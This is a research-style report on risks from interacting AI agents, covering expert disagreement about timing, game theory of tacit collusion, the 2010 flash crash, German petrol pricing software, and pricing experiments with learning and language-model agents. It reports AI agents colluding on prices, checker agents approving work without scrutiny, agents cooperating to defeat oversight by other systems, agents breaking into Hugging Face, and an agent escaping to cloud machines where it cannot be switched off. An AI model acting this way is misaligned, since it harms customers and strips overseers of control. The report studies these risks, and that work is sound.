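# Are the risks from interacting AI agents hypothetical or near-term? How researchers weigh the disagreement

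## What agent-interaction risks are and what researchers dispute

Agent-interaction risks are possible harms from the way several AI agents affect one another. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. For example, an agent books a flight, while a chatbot only explains how to book one. Researchers disagree sharply about how much harm to expect when many agents interact. One prominent warning, from September 2026, gives a timeframe of six to twelve months. Other researchers think serious harm is much further off, that any harm will stay small, or that people are mislabeling ordinary security failures, though few say serious harm is impossible.

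In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "agent" for systems that are more autonomous, self-sufficient and goal-directed than other software, though they admit that the line is not always clear. They call the person or organisation an agent acts for its "principal".

AI agents now meet one another more often because people are deploying more of them. Businesses want agents because a system that acts and adapts without waiting for a human has an edge over one that waits. Software is also cheap to copy, so a developer that has paid to train a model can run millions of instances. In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues still described groups of advanced agents as rare, though some already traded million-dollar assets or recommended actions to commanders in battle. Some interactions take place inside one company, which sets several copies of a model to work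 on one job. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, stress that an agent will sometimes face what amounts to its own clone and at other times an agent that a different company built to serve different interests.

### Three ways for a group of agents to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by asking whether the agents want the same thing and whether people want them to cooperate.

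Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. For example, all drivers want to avoid crashes, and they are safe if everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, but they will collide if half follow each rule. Having the same goal here means having identical preferences over outcomes, so two agents that want a prize only one can win do not qualify. Two humans rarely meet that standard, but a developer can give two AI agents exactly the same goal.

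Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate and do damage as a result. Suppose a diner asks an AI assistant to find a good table for Saturday. The assistant could reserve one at every restaurant in town within minutes and let the diner choose later. One such assistant would be a nuisance, but if every diner had one, restaurants would be fully booked and still half empty. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a setting where interests partly overlap. An outcome is off the frontier if another available outcome would leave at least one party better off and no party worse off. This definition covers overfishing a lake as well as wars and lawsuits, so conflict in this sense doesn't require hostility.

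Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people want them to compete or stay separate. For example, two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road might each use software to set prices. If both programs learn that undercutting only starts a price war, both keep prices high and drivers pay more. This can happen without any communication between the programs. Competition law traditionally separates explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they don't. Hammond and colleagues expect that distinction to break down for AI agents, whose communication may look nothing like ours. They also apply the term outside markets, such as when an agent assigned to check another agent's work learns to approve it without proper scrutiny.

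Progress in AI affects these failures differently. Better communication and better reasoning about others should reduce miscoordination, but they may worsen conflict and collusion, because these stem from incentives, which more capable agents pursue more effectively. *Institutional AI* (2026) likewise argues that shared standards and error handling can fix miscoordination, while conflict and collusion result from incentives. It also argues that under certain conditions agents will inevitably drift towards conflict and collusion, whatever their safety training. Hammond and colleagues are more cautious, and list training for cooperative dispositions among the possible remedies. Some of the dispute over timing may arise because people thinking of miscoordination expect better models to solve the problem, while those thinking of collusion expect better models to make it worse.

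Behind the failures stand seven risk factors, the mechanisms that can bring them about:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another does not, and may have reason to keep it back.
- Network effects: a small change in who deals with whom shifts the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training and market competition favour agents with undesirable habits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that keep adapting to one another fall into feedback loops.
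- Commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises, or can make believable threats.
- Emergent agency: a collection of agents shows goals or abilities that no member has.
- Multi-agent security: connections between agents give attackers new targets and new methods.

The factors overlap, and Hammond and colleagues do not present the list as complete. Private information can start a conflict, mutual adaptation can escalate it, and a lack of trust can keep it going. Some of the resulting harm comes from the agents' incompetence or vulnerability to attack and has little to do with their goals.

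Hammond and colleagues leave out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. Not every expert thinks the remaining risks deserve their own category. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, lists multi-agent risks separately, but one participant objected that they are "more a catalyst of other risks". Another suspected that they would be the mechanism by which people lose track of millions of autonomous agents. The two comments are compatible, but if agents collectively carried out a cyberattack, the first expert would classify it as a cyberattack risk and the second as a multi-agent risk.

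### Why aligning each agent is not enough

Much AI safety research aims at alignment, which in this literature usually means making an individual system act on its principal's values and preferences. Hammond and colleagues argue that a group of agents could be unsafe even if each one were aligned.

The simplest reason that loyal agents can still cause harm is that their principals' interests conflict. An assistant that books every restaurant in town for its user is perfectly aligned with that user, at other diners' expense. Bariach and Law give the example of a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and come home with the catch, so fewer will turn back next time. Among humans, laws and reputation partly restrain the ten, but Bariach and Law think that agents so far have no comparable social restraints.

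Errors also compound when agents work in a chain. If each of twenty agents passes on a correct result 99 per cent of the time and nobody catches the mistakes, the chain succeeds about 82 per cent of the time (0.99^20). An error rate that looks negligible in one agent therefore spoils nearly one job in five. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, which makes a second copy a poor check on the first.

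An attacker could also combine the abilities of different models by splitting a cyberattack into steps that each look innocent and giving them to different models, all of which had passed their safety tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that some hazards are absent when agents operate individually, so nobody can predict them by testing one agent at a time. Cooperation between AI systems could also undermine several methods for keeping advanced AI safe, which have one system watch or challenge another and assume that the two will not work together.

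In its strongest form, the claim is that capable, aligned agents with arbitrarily similar objectives may still produce arbitrarily disastrous outcomes. This is a claim about what is possible and doesn't establish how often real situations look like that. A sceptic can accept it and still expect such disasters to be rare, especially where owners are legally responsible for what their agents do. Hammond and colleagues note that AI could also help to settle conflicts, by searching for better compromises or monitoring agreements. They say their report almost entirely neglects the benefits of multi-agent systems.

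### Four questions under two words

People who argue about whether these risks are "hypothetical" or "near-term" tend to treat four questions as one: whether the harm can happen, whether it has happened, when it will happen at a damaging scale, and how bad it would be.

In this report, a harm is hypothetical if arguments or models support it but nobody has yet observed it outside experiments, and near-term if someone expects it within about five years. Neither word describes how severe the harm would be. A harm can be both hypothetical and near-term, and one that already occurs on a small scale may never grow. In its February 2025 announcement of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the Cooperative AI Foundation conceded that "the majority of these dynamics have not yet emerged" and in the same paragraph called for urgent evaluation. These positions are consistent because the Foundation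 was conceding what had not happened so far and calling for evaluation because of what could happen in the next few years.

Two people can disagree about the risk of price collusion between shopping agents, which buy or sell online on someone's behalf, while agreeing on much of the evidence. Both accept that agents selling for rival shops can learn to keep prices high. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) summarises a study by the AI company Anthropic in which pricing agents colluded, and simpler pricing software has raised prices in a real market. Both people accept these findings too. They therefore agree that the harm is possible, and that collusion between language-model agents in particular is still hypothetical in the sense just given.

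Now ask them how much customers will overpay three years from now. A rough estimate multiplies four quantities:

yearly overcharge = S × a × c × m

Here S is what people spend in online shops each year, a is the share of that spending for which agents set the price, c is the share of those sales in which the agents collude, and m is the part of the price that collusion adds. This illustration sets S at 1 trillion dollars and uses invented figures for the rest. Ruth expects agents to price 40 per cent of sales, collude in half of those and add 10 per cent, which comes to 20 billion dollars a year. Daniel expects agents to price 5 per cent of sales, collude in a tenth of those and add 3 per cent, which comes to 150 million dollars a year. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than 130, and all three assumptions contribute to the gap. Daniel might accept all of Ruth's figures for a date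 fifteen years later.

They can also agree on timing and still disagree about severity. If Daniel accepts the 20 billion figure, he may still say that an overcharge moves money from customers to shops, that regulators can spot it and courts can order some of it back, and that it does not belong on a list with attacks on power grids. Ruth may answer that most customers never get refunds. This is a real disagreement, but asking whether the risk is "hypothetical" does not help settle it.

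A convincing experiment might have settled for both of them whether the harm is possible, but it would have given them very little evidence about a, which depends on how fast shops adopt agents.

### Three positions

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is the best-known spokesman for people who expect serious harm soon. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The essay's most repeated claim is that in six to twelve months a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", as the headline of TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* worded it. The claim is narrower than it sounds, because Amodei meant a more capable version of the group of OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer, as Franzen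 (2026) explained in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reported that the warning applied unless companies devote more time to safeguards. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, reported that Amodei warned of billions of dollars in damage, with more to come if AI grows more powerful without guardrails.

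So the forecast gives a date for a capability, assuming that safeguards do not get more time. In a follow-up essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei rejected the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster and argued that the risk depends on what builders and governments choose to do. That view is reasonable, but it makes his warning hard to judge, because if companies slow down and no swarm appears, both Amodei and his critics can claim to have been right. Bariach and Law take a similar but milder position. They expect agents to face the fishing boats' predicament "soon" but give neither a date nor a sum.

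The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept much of the predicted direction but doubt the predicted speed and scale. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without being anything like a separate species. They argue partly that organisations adopt new technology slowly. Their position has since shifted somewhat. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) call for urgent action because agents might soon make widespread cyberattacks possible, and they admit that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. They still reject the step from "agents can attack computers" to "an agent out of control is inherently catastrophic", and would rather name each specific danger and build defences against it. They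 also observe that the recent misbehaviour came to light while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, which gives society some time to react.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that an AI takeover of the internet is unlikely anytime soon, because the most capable models need massive data centres and few places in the world could host a runaway copy. He would find the fear more realistic if there were evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, described to Ortutay the kind of escape Thickstun doubts, in which an agent arranges to run on a cloud provider's machines, where its developer can no longer switch it off. Their disagreement depends on how much suitable hardware exists outside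 the big developers and on whether anyone would notice who was using it.

A third group says that people are misdescribing ordinary engineering failures. Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents in the summer's incidents "did exactly what they were trained to do" inside test environments with extremely lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, called the Hugging Face break-in negligence. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argues that "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the important issues. Archer and Suhendra's *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026) is subtitled "But they still pose risks". The group disputes what caused the failures, and therefore who is to blame and what to fix, rather than whether there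 is a problem. Kapoor and Narayanan side with this group on the Hugging Face case, which they think known methods of control would have prevented. They disagree with it about the future, because they do not believe that decades-old security practice will be enough for more capable agents.

Misra's account is more compatible with the taxonomy than the heated argument suggests. He also said that the agents communicated because they "were rewarded for communicating with each other". Hammond and colleagues would call that a selection pressure, and their taxonomy does not require an agent to have an agenda of its own. Their scope rule is a sharper test of whether the case counts as an agent-interaction risk. If one agent alone in the same badly secured environment would have done the same damage, the case is a security failure and does not count.

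## What game theory and older automated markets lead us to expect

Well before anyone deployed capable agents in large numbers, researchers argued that interacting AI systems could do harm. Three research agendas from 2020 made this case: Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Dafoe and colleagues' *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, and Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Hammond and colleagues, whose report Clifton helped to write, cite the first two in arguing that aligned agents can still come into conflict. In 2020 hardly anyone could test such a claim on capable agents, so the case had to rest on the record of simpler software and on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

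### A pricing game

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle and reset their prices every week. If both keep the price high, each earns 10 a week. A shop that undercuts the other takes most of the customers and earns 18 that week. The other shop then cuts its price for good, and both earn 6 a week.

Whether high prices last depends on how much a shop cares about later weeks. Let δ be the weight it puts on next week's profit relative to this week's, so that 10 next week is worth 10δ now, 10 the week after is worth 10δ², and so on. A shop that always keeps its price high gets 10/(1 − δ) in total. A shop that undercuts gets 18 once and 6 in every later week, or 18 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is at least as profitable if

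10/(1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 10 ≥ 18 − 12δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (18 − 10)/(18 − 6) ≈ 0.67

With δ at 0.9, a shop earns 100 by keeping its price high and 72 by undercutting. With δ at 0.5, it earns 20 by keeping its price high and 24 by undercutting, so it undercuts. Two patient shops can therefore overcharge customers indefinitely, even though they never exchange a message or make an agreement and each does what is best for its owner.

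Software matters here mainly because it is fast. If the second shop needs k weeks to notice the lower price, the undercutter earns 18 in each of those weeks, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 0.67. With δ at 0.95, undercutting doesn't pay against a rival that reacts after one week, but it does against one that takes twelve, because 0.95^12 is about 0.54. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) similarly argues that a program that quickly detects and responds to price cuts leaves rivals little time to profit from them, so they are less likely to try. On this reasoning, faster and more attentive sellers make high prices easier to sustain.

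### Shared flaws and unrestrained rivals

Agents that share a flaw can be much more likely to fail together than agents that fail independently. Suppose ten agents each run one pump in a city's water system, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01^10, or 10^-20, which is too small to plan for. If the ten agents run on the same model and every failure comes from one flaw in it, they all fail on the same days. The probability is then 1 per cent, and the city loses all ten pumps three or four times a year on average.

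On an average day 0.1 agents fail in both cases, so nobody can tell the two cities apart by testing one agent at a time. Even a small overlap makes joint failure far more likely. If only a tenth of each agent's failures come from the shared flaw, all ten fail together with a probability of about 0.1 per cent, which is 10^17 times the figure for independent agents. Hammond and colleagues list this kind of uniformity among the ways a network of agents can fail. The arithmetic is certain, but researchers have to measure what fraction of their failures real agents share.

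Bariach and Law argue that competition can make good behaviour less common, using their example of fishing boats in which only those that ignored the whale warning came home with a catch. The argument requires that agents differ in how restrained they are, that restrained agents earn less, and that owners copy whatever earns more. The population can then change without any individual agent changing, because people deploy more of the successful kind.

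This could happen quickly. Suppose a tenth of all agents are unrestrained, and the ratio of unrestrained to restrained agents rises by 20 per cent each round. After twelve rounds, unrestrained agents would make up half the population. If fines made the ratio fall by 10 per cent each round instead, their share would shrink from a tenth to 3 per cent over the same period. So the same mechanism can spread bad behaviour or remove it, depending on whether unrestrained agents still do better than restrained ones once fines and reputation are taken into account.

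Bariach and Law's argument depends mostly on the premise that AI agents will compete without fines or reputations to restrain them. But even in the fishing story, some captains turn back because they fear a fine, and a company whose agent breaks the law may lose customers or end up in court. They grant that training safe agents remains essential and that an environment with more safe agents is probably safer, but they claim that such training won't be enough by itself.

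### From possible to probable

All three arguments are open to the objection that they show what can happen but not how often. In the pricing game, for example, the calculation assumed that both shops start with high prices and answer any cut with a permanent one. It is also stable for both to charge the low price from the first week, however patient they are, because a shop that raises its price alone loses its customers. Many patterns in between are stable too. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) explains that this holds for repeated games in general. According to the folk theorem, a result in game theory, sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes. A regulator who knows that δ exceeds 0.67 therefore knows that high prices could last, but not how likely they are to do so.

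Salcedo (2015) went further, arguing that optimised pricing algorithms will inevitably end up colluding. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) point out that this result depends on each program being able to read its rivals' algorithms from time to time while those algorithms stay unchanged. They call the result's practical relevance controversial.

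The best reply is that models have sometimes described a failure before it occurred. In 2008 the economists Huang and Wang published a model of market crashes that can happen without bad news. Dealers who stand ready to buy must tie up money and bear risk, so they keep their capacity small, and a sudden wave of selling can exceed it. Prices then have to fall a long way before anyone will buy. US markets crashed two years later. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared trading records with the theory and found that the crash unfolded much as the model described. Huang and Wang's model did not predict when a crash would occur, and its mechanism does not require computers. A model Weill published in 2007 fitted less well. It implied that dealers would buy only after prices had bottomed out, but in the crash they bought while prices were falling.

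Theory is therefore most useful for identifying conditions to watch, such as how fast sellers react, how many agents share a model, and how much selling the buyers can absorb. The objection also applies to optimists, because a game that permits both harmful and harmless outcomes gives no grounds for confidence that the harmless one will occur. Estimating the probability of either outcome requires looking at what automated systems have done.

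### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices dropped by 9 per cent, wiping out more than a trillion dollars within thirty minutes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?* US regulators traced the start to a mutual fund company that wanted to protect its shareholdings by selling 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars in total. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Heavier trading therefore made the program sell faster, even if the extra volume came from other programs trading the same contracts back and forth.

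In about thirteen minutes it sold some 35,000 contracts. By then, buyers' outstanding orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to recover.

Kirilenko and colleagues studied how the market's middlemen, who buy and resell within the day, behaved during the crash. They had records of every E-mini transaction on that day and the three days before it, from more than 15,000 accounts. They sorted the accounts by their trading on the three earlier, ordinary days, so that behaviour in the crash could not affect the sorting, and classed the 16 most active middlemen as high-frequency traders. Those 16 accounts made up about a third of ordinary trading volume, but together they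 never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Even with the slower middlemen included, the total stayed below 6,000, less than a twelfth of the fund company's order.

The high-frequency traders also kept trading much as usual. Kirilenko and colleagues measured, second by second, how these traders' holdings moved with the price, and found no significant change in the pattern while prices collapsed. They did find a change among the slower middlemen. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further.

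The crash is close to what theorists of interacting agents describe. No program needed to malfunction, and anyone who had tested the 16 fast traders on any of the previous three days would have seen roughly the behaviour they showed in the crash. The same sell order would have done much less damage in a market with enough willing buyers, so the crash passes Hammond and colleagues' test of a harm that one system could not have caused in essentially the same way alone. It passes even though the selling program was crude and it is fair to blame the company that set it to ignore the price. The crash is weaker evidence about automation itself, since a huge sale can overwhelm human dealers too. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the crash seemed an isolated event until October 2014, when sudden price swings hit the market for US government bonds, and suggest such events may be part of a "new normal".

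### Petrol stations in Germany

The flash crash was over within the hour. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that German petrol prices rose slowly after pricing software became widely available to stations in 2017. The software's developers said that most customers let it set prices without human intervention.

No public record showed which stations had adopted the software, so Assad and colleagues looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted abruptly within four weeks. About a fifth of stations showed such shifts, mostly around mid-2017, which fits when the software came onto the market.

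Adopters might have differed from other stations anyway, perhaps because better-run stations buy new software sooner. Assad and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of adoption using the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, which they treated as a proxy for encouragement from the brand's headquarters. Clark and Ershov, two members of the team, report that adoption raised margins (the gap between a station's selling price and its costs) by roughly 15 per cent. If the margin is 8 cents on a litre that sells for 1.40 euros (invented figures), that adds about one cent to the price.

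Comparing markets is more informative, because software that merely predicts demand better should help a station with no nearby rival about as much as one with several. The effect was much stronger where stations had competitors. In places with only two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 per cent if all of them adopted the software, compared with similar places where none did. Bichler and colleagues report the same pattern with a smaller estimate, 28 per cent in markets with two stations that both adopted, and no change in local monopolies. Adopters also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, while their response to price rises stayed the same. In the kettle game, the same behaviour makes undercutting unprofitable.

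Collusion is thus a good explanation of the petrol data, though not a proven one. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand. The team also couldn't see whether neighbouring stations used the same software. If they did, one supplier's program might have been coordinating its customers' prices, which is a different problem from rival programs learning not to undercut each other. The stations' software may also have been much simpler than a modern AI agent. Either side could cite this, since the result may not carry over to modern agents, or sustained overcharging may take very little intelligence.

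### Sellers that learn in simulation

Assad and colleagues studied a real market but could not look inside the software. Calvano and colleagues built simulated sellers, so they knew exactly what each would do in every situation and could intervene to see how a rival responded.

Their sellers used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. In the basic version, two sellers each choose among 15 prices and remember only the last pair of prices. That makes 225 possible situations and 3,375 combinations of a situation and a price. For each combination, a seller's program stores an estimate, Q, of the profit that will follow from now on. After every sale period it updates one estimate:

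new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit just earned + δ × best Q in the new situation)

Here α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and δ is the weight on the next period, as in the kettle game. At first the sellers pick prices at random. Over time they experiment less and increasingly choose the price with the highest Q. Nobody tells them to collude, and they can communicate only through their prices.

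Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment and scored the sellers' profits on a scale where 0 is ordinary competition and 100 per cent is a perfect cartel. Across a wide range of settings, two sellers scored between 70 and 90 per cent. In the setting the study examines most closely, the average was 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

High profits alone do not prove collusion, because badly trained sellers might overlook the chance to undercut. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller cut its price in response, and both prices returned to their earlier levels over the next several periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut lost money for the seller that made it. The researchers also made the sellers put less weight on future profits. When they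 lowered δ to 0.35, slightly below the point at which the threat of a permanent price war could sustain full cartel prices in this market, the score fell to 16 per cent. Sellers that had learned to overcharge by mistake should not have been so sensitive to the value of future profits.

### How easily such sellers collude

Later work disputes the result on several grounds, starting with whether the sellers really punish one another. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) reports a replication and suggests that the programs may only have learned to return to their usual price after a disturbance. But Calvano and colleagues had found that after a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again. This is hard to explain as a simple return to the usual price but makes sense as punishment.

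Other critics attribute the apparent collusion to poor learning. Abada and Lambin argue that the programs did not try enough alternatives, as *Learning to Charge More* (2025) recounts. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites later work that finds no collusion among Q-learning sellers that experiment enough. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply to a different critique, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues maintain that sellers that experiment at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies. Part of the disagreement may come from when the experimenting stops. In the 2020 study it fades away, which matters because a seller cannot learn to reward a rival's restraint while that rival is still choosing prices at random. Simulations cannot show whether real sellers keep experimenting.

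For years, the most damaging objection was that the sellers learned too slowly. In a typical setting, the 2020 sellers needed about 850,000 periods to settle. If prices change once an hour, as they did on average at the German stations, that is about 97 years. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged the problem but noted that profits start to rise long before the sellers settle, and guessed that better algorithms would learn faster.

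Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested that guess with a more modern method called soft actor-critic. Q-learning treats 15 prices as 15 unrelated options, so it learns nothing about one price from trying another. Frick's sellers used neural networks that generalise from one price to similar ones. They could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years at one price an hour. The petrol stations' margins took a couple of years to rise, so the simulations are now too slow by a factor of about three, down from nearly fifty. Reliability is still a problem, because the rival's punishment made a price cut unprofitable in only 36 per cent of Frick's tests. In the rest, a price cut typically gained the seller only hundredths of a per cent.

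Companies could also train their software before using it, which would make the number of periods matter less. But sellers seem to learn how to collude with a particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new partners, the score dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to the old level. Bichler and colleagues describe work by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which collusion broke down when sellers moved from their training environment to a different market. Bichler and colleagues add that there is little evidence that companies use Q-learning to set prices, and conclude that the size of the threat beyond the documented cases remains in dispute.

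Some of this argument is about the word "collusion" more than the harm. Economists usually use the term only when punishments keep prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) challenges the view that programs which reach high prices without threats must be too badly designed to matter. Bichler and colleagues cite an experiment by Hansen and colleagues in which two copies of the same learning method sometimes tried high and low prices at the same moments, and ended up charging too much as a result. As with the ten pumps, the harm came from similarity and involved no punishment. Customers pay the same overcharge either way, but a regulator would need a different remedy, because a ban on retaliation would not stop this kind of overcharging.

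The criticisms don't rule out learned collusion, but they make its frequency very uncertain. Researchers have since turned to pricing experiments with language models, which, unlike Q-learning sellers, have already been trained on text about price wars when the experiment begins.

### Two readings of the same record

People who expect serious harm soon can point out that interactions between simple programs have already done damage. The 2010 crash took less than an hour and arose from ordinary trading software and one badly specified order. Petrol stations in Germany seem to have overcharged drivers for years without any agreement to do so. Assad and colleagues could detect this only because German law makes stations publish their prices. In markets without such records, the same harm could go unobserved and so still count as hypothetical. The published prices also helped the software track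 competitors' prices, so a rule meant to help drivers may have made collusion easier.

Sceptics can answer that these episodes were limited. A five-second trading pause halted the fall in E-mini prices, and most prices were close to their earlier levels little more than half an hour after the selling began. Pricing software can also be investigated and challenged in court. British investigators caught poster sellers who used simple programs to run a price-fixing cartel on Amazon. By mid-2023 tenants had filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that it helped landlords coordinate. Calvano and colleagues point out that courts can demand a pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which they could never do with a human manager.

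This is more reassuring when somebody has the authority to step in. All E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, which could stop everyone at once. Trading in individual shares is spread over many venues, and the trouble there continued after the pause. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. The petrol case had no equivalent of the pause. Competition law in most countries forbids agreements between sellers, so a station that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no rule, even if its neighbours do the same and prices rise.

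Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, uses markets as a model for governing AI agents because they divide power among different institutions. By default, he expects a worse arrangement, in which a few platforms each tightly control their own agents and nobody can settle disputes between platforms. If he is right, the E-mini exchange is a poor guide to how well people will contain failures among agents from different companies, and the petrol stations are a better one. The sceptics' case is strongest where agents meet on a single platform whose operator can see and stop any transaction.

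## Experiments with language-model agents and what they can prove

Pricing experiments with language models are quick to set up. A researcher can describe a market in a page of plain English, start two agents and have a result within days.

### Two sellers, two prompts

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, reused Calvano and colleagues' simulated market but used GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, to set the price for each of two firms. Each period, each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices along with its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents could not exchange messages, and the prompt did not mention that their rival was software. Their instructions were to seek the highest long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating or retaliating.

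Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the prompt. In one, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. In the other, they noted that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. They ran each version 21 times for 300 periods and compared the average prices over the last 50 periods with two calculated prices, the one firms would set if each competed for itself and the one a monopolist owning both firms would choose. Both versions led to prices and profits above the competitive level. The first led to much higher prices than the second, some above the monopolist's, and to profits close to the maximum.

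If sellers set one price an hour, 300 periods take twelve and a half days, whereas the 2020 sellers would need about 97 years. The old objection that such software learns too slowly therefore does not apply to language models.

The agents' notes mentioned avoiding price wars more often under the first version. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs to an early period, replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose again. They did this about 3,000 times, covering three different sentences, both agents in all 42 runs, and twelve periods. Prices were substantially higher than without the planted sentence. So notes of this kind can raise prices, but they may explain only a small part of the overcharge, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

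Fish and colleagues did their main runs in December 2023 and January 2024, which is old for this field. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) is also old. It found that agents choosing how much to sell of several goods divided the markets between them. But Fish and colleagues repeated their test in February 2026 with the much more capable GPT-5.2 and report that the result holds.

### How much depends on the set-up

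Later experiments show that the result is easy to change. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) uses a market that is harder on sellers, in which two firms offer identical goods and the cheaper one takes every customer. Most older pricing algorithms end up setting prices close to cost in this market. But agents built like those of Fish and colleagues, which read the raw price history and post one price each period, still kept prices high.

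In a second design, the model received a summary of its own past profits and, only every 25 or 50 periods, produced a set of probabilities from which the software drew prices. Two agents of this kind drifted towards the competitive price. The designs differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate a cause, but it does show that a regulator cannot predict the prices from the model and the prompt alone. The second design also needs far fewer calls to the model, so a shop that sells cheap goods might choose it just to save money and unintentionally benefit its customers.

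Collusion also depends on how similar the sellers are. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that identical agents kept prices up if they gave enough weight to future profits, and that making the agents different weakened the effect. Differences in model size were an exception, because a larger model could set a high price for a smaller one to follow. The effect ranged from 22 per cent with DeepSeek-R1 to 57 per cent with another model. Real competitors will often use different software, so experiments that pair two copies of one agent probably overstate the danger. They may not overstate it by much, because Fish and colleagues still found prices above the competitive level when the two firms used different versions of the prompt.

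Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight sellers that all had the same costs. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board, which Anthropic also calls collusion. The private agreements are clear evidence of collusion, but the matching is weaker evidence, because sellers with identical costs would also post identical prices if competition had pushed prices down to cost. The post does not give the matched price, so readers cannot rule this out.

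### Fifteen risks in miniature

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report the broadest set of experiments in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. They built small simulations of 15 ways a group of agents can go wrong, such as fixing prices, following a mistaken majority or garbling a message as it passes down a chain. They conclude that these failures arise frequently and are not pathological cases, but most of the simulations ran only a handful of times.

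Huang and colleagues ran a pricing test in which three sellers, each with a cost of 10, posted prices for ten rounds and could send one another public messages. The researchers counted a run as collusion if prices kept rising or stayed at 15 or more. That happened in one of five runs with a plain prompt, in none of five with added advice to value long-term returns, and in three of five when the prompt also gave the sellers a patient, reward-seeking persona. The researchers suggest that personas and greater capability raise the risk, but five runs per prompt are too few to support this. Even if the plain and persona prompts had the same effect, chance would split four collusive runs 3–1 or 4–0 between them slightly more than half the time.

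Another simulation tested a shared resource. Five agents used one server with 20 units of computing power, and in each round every agent asked for between 2 and 8 units. If the requests came to more than 20, the server cut everyone's share:

units received = units requested × (20 / total requested)²

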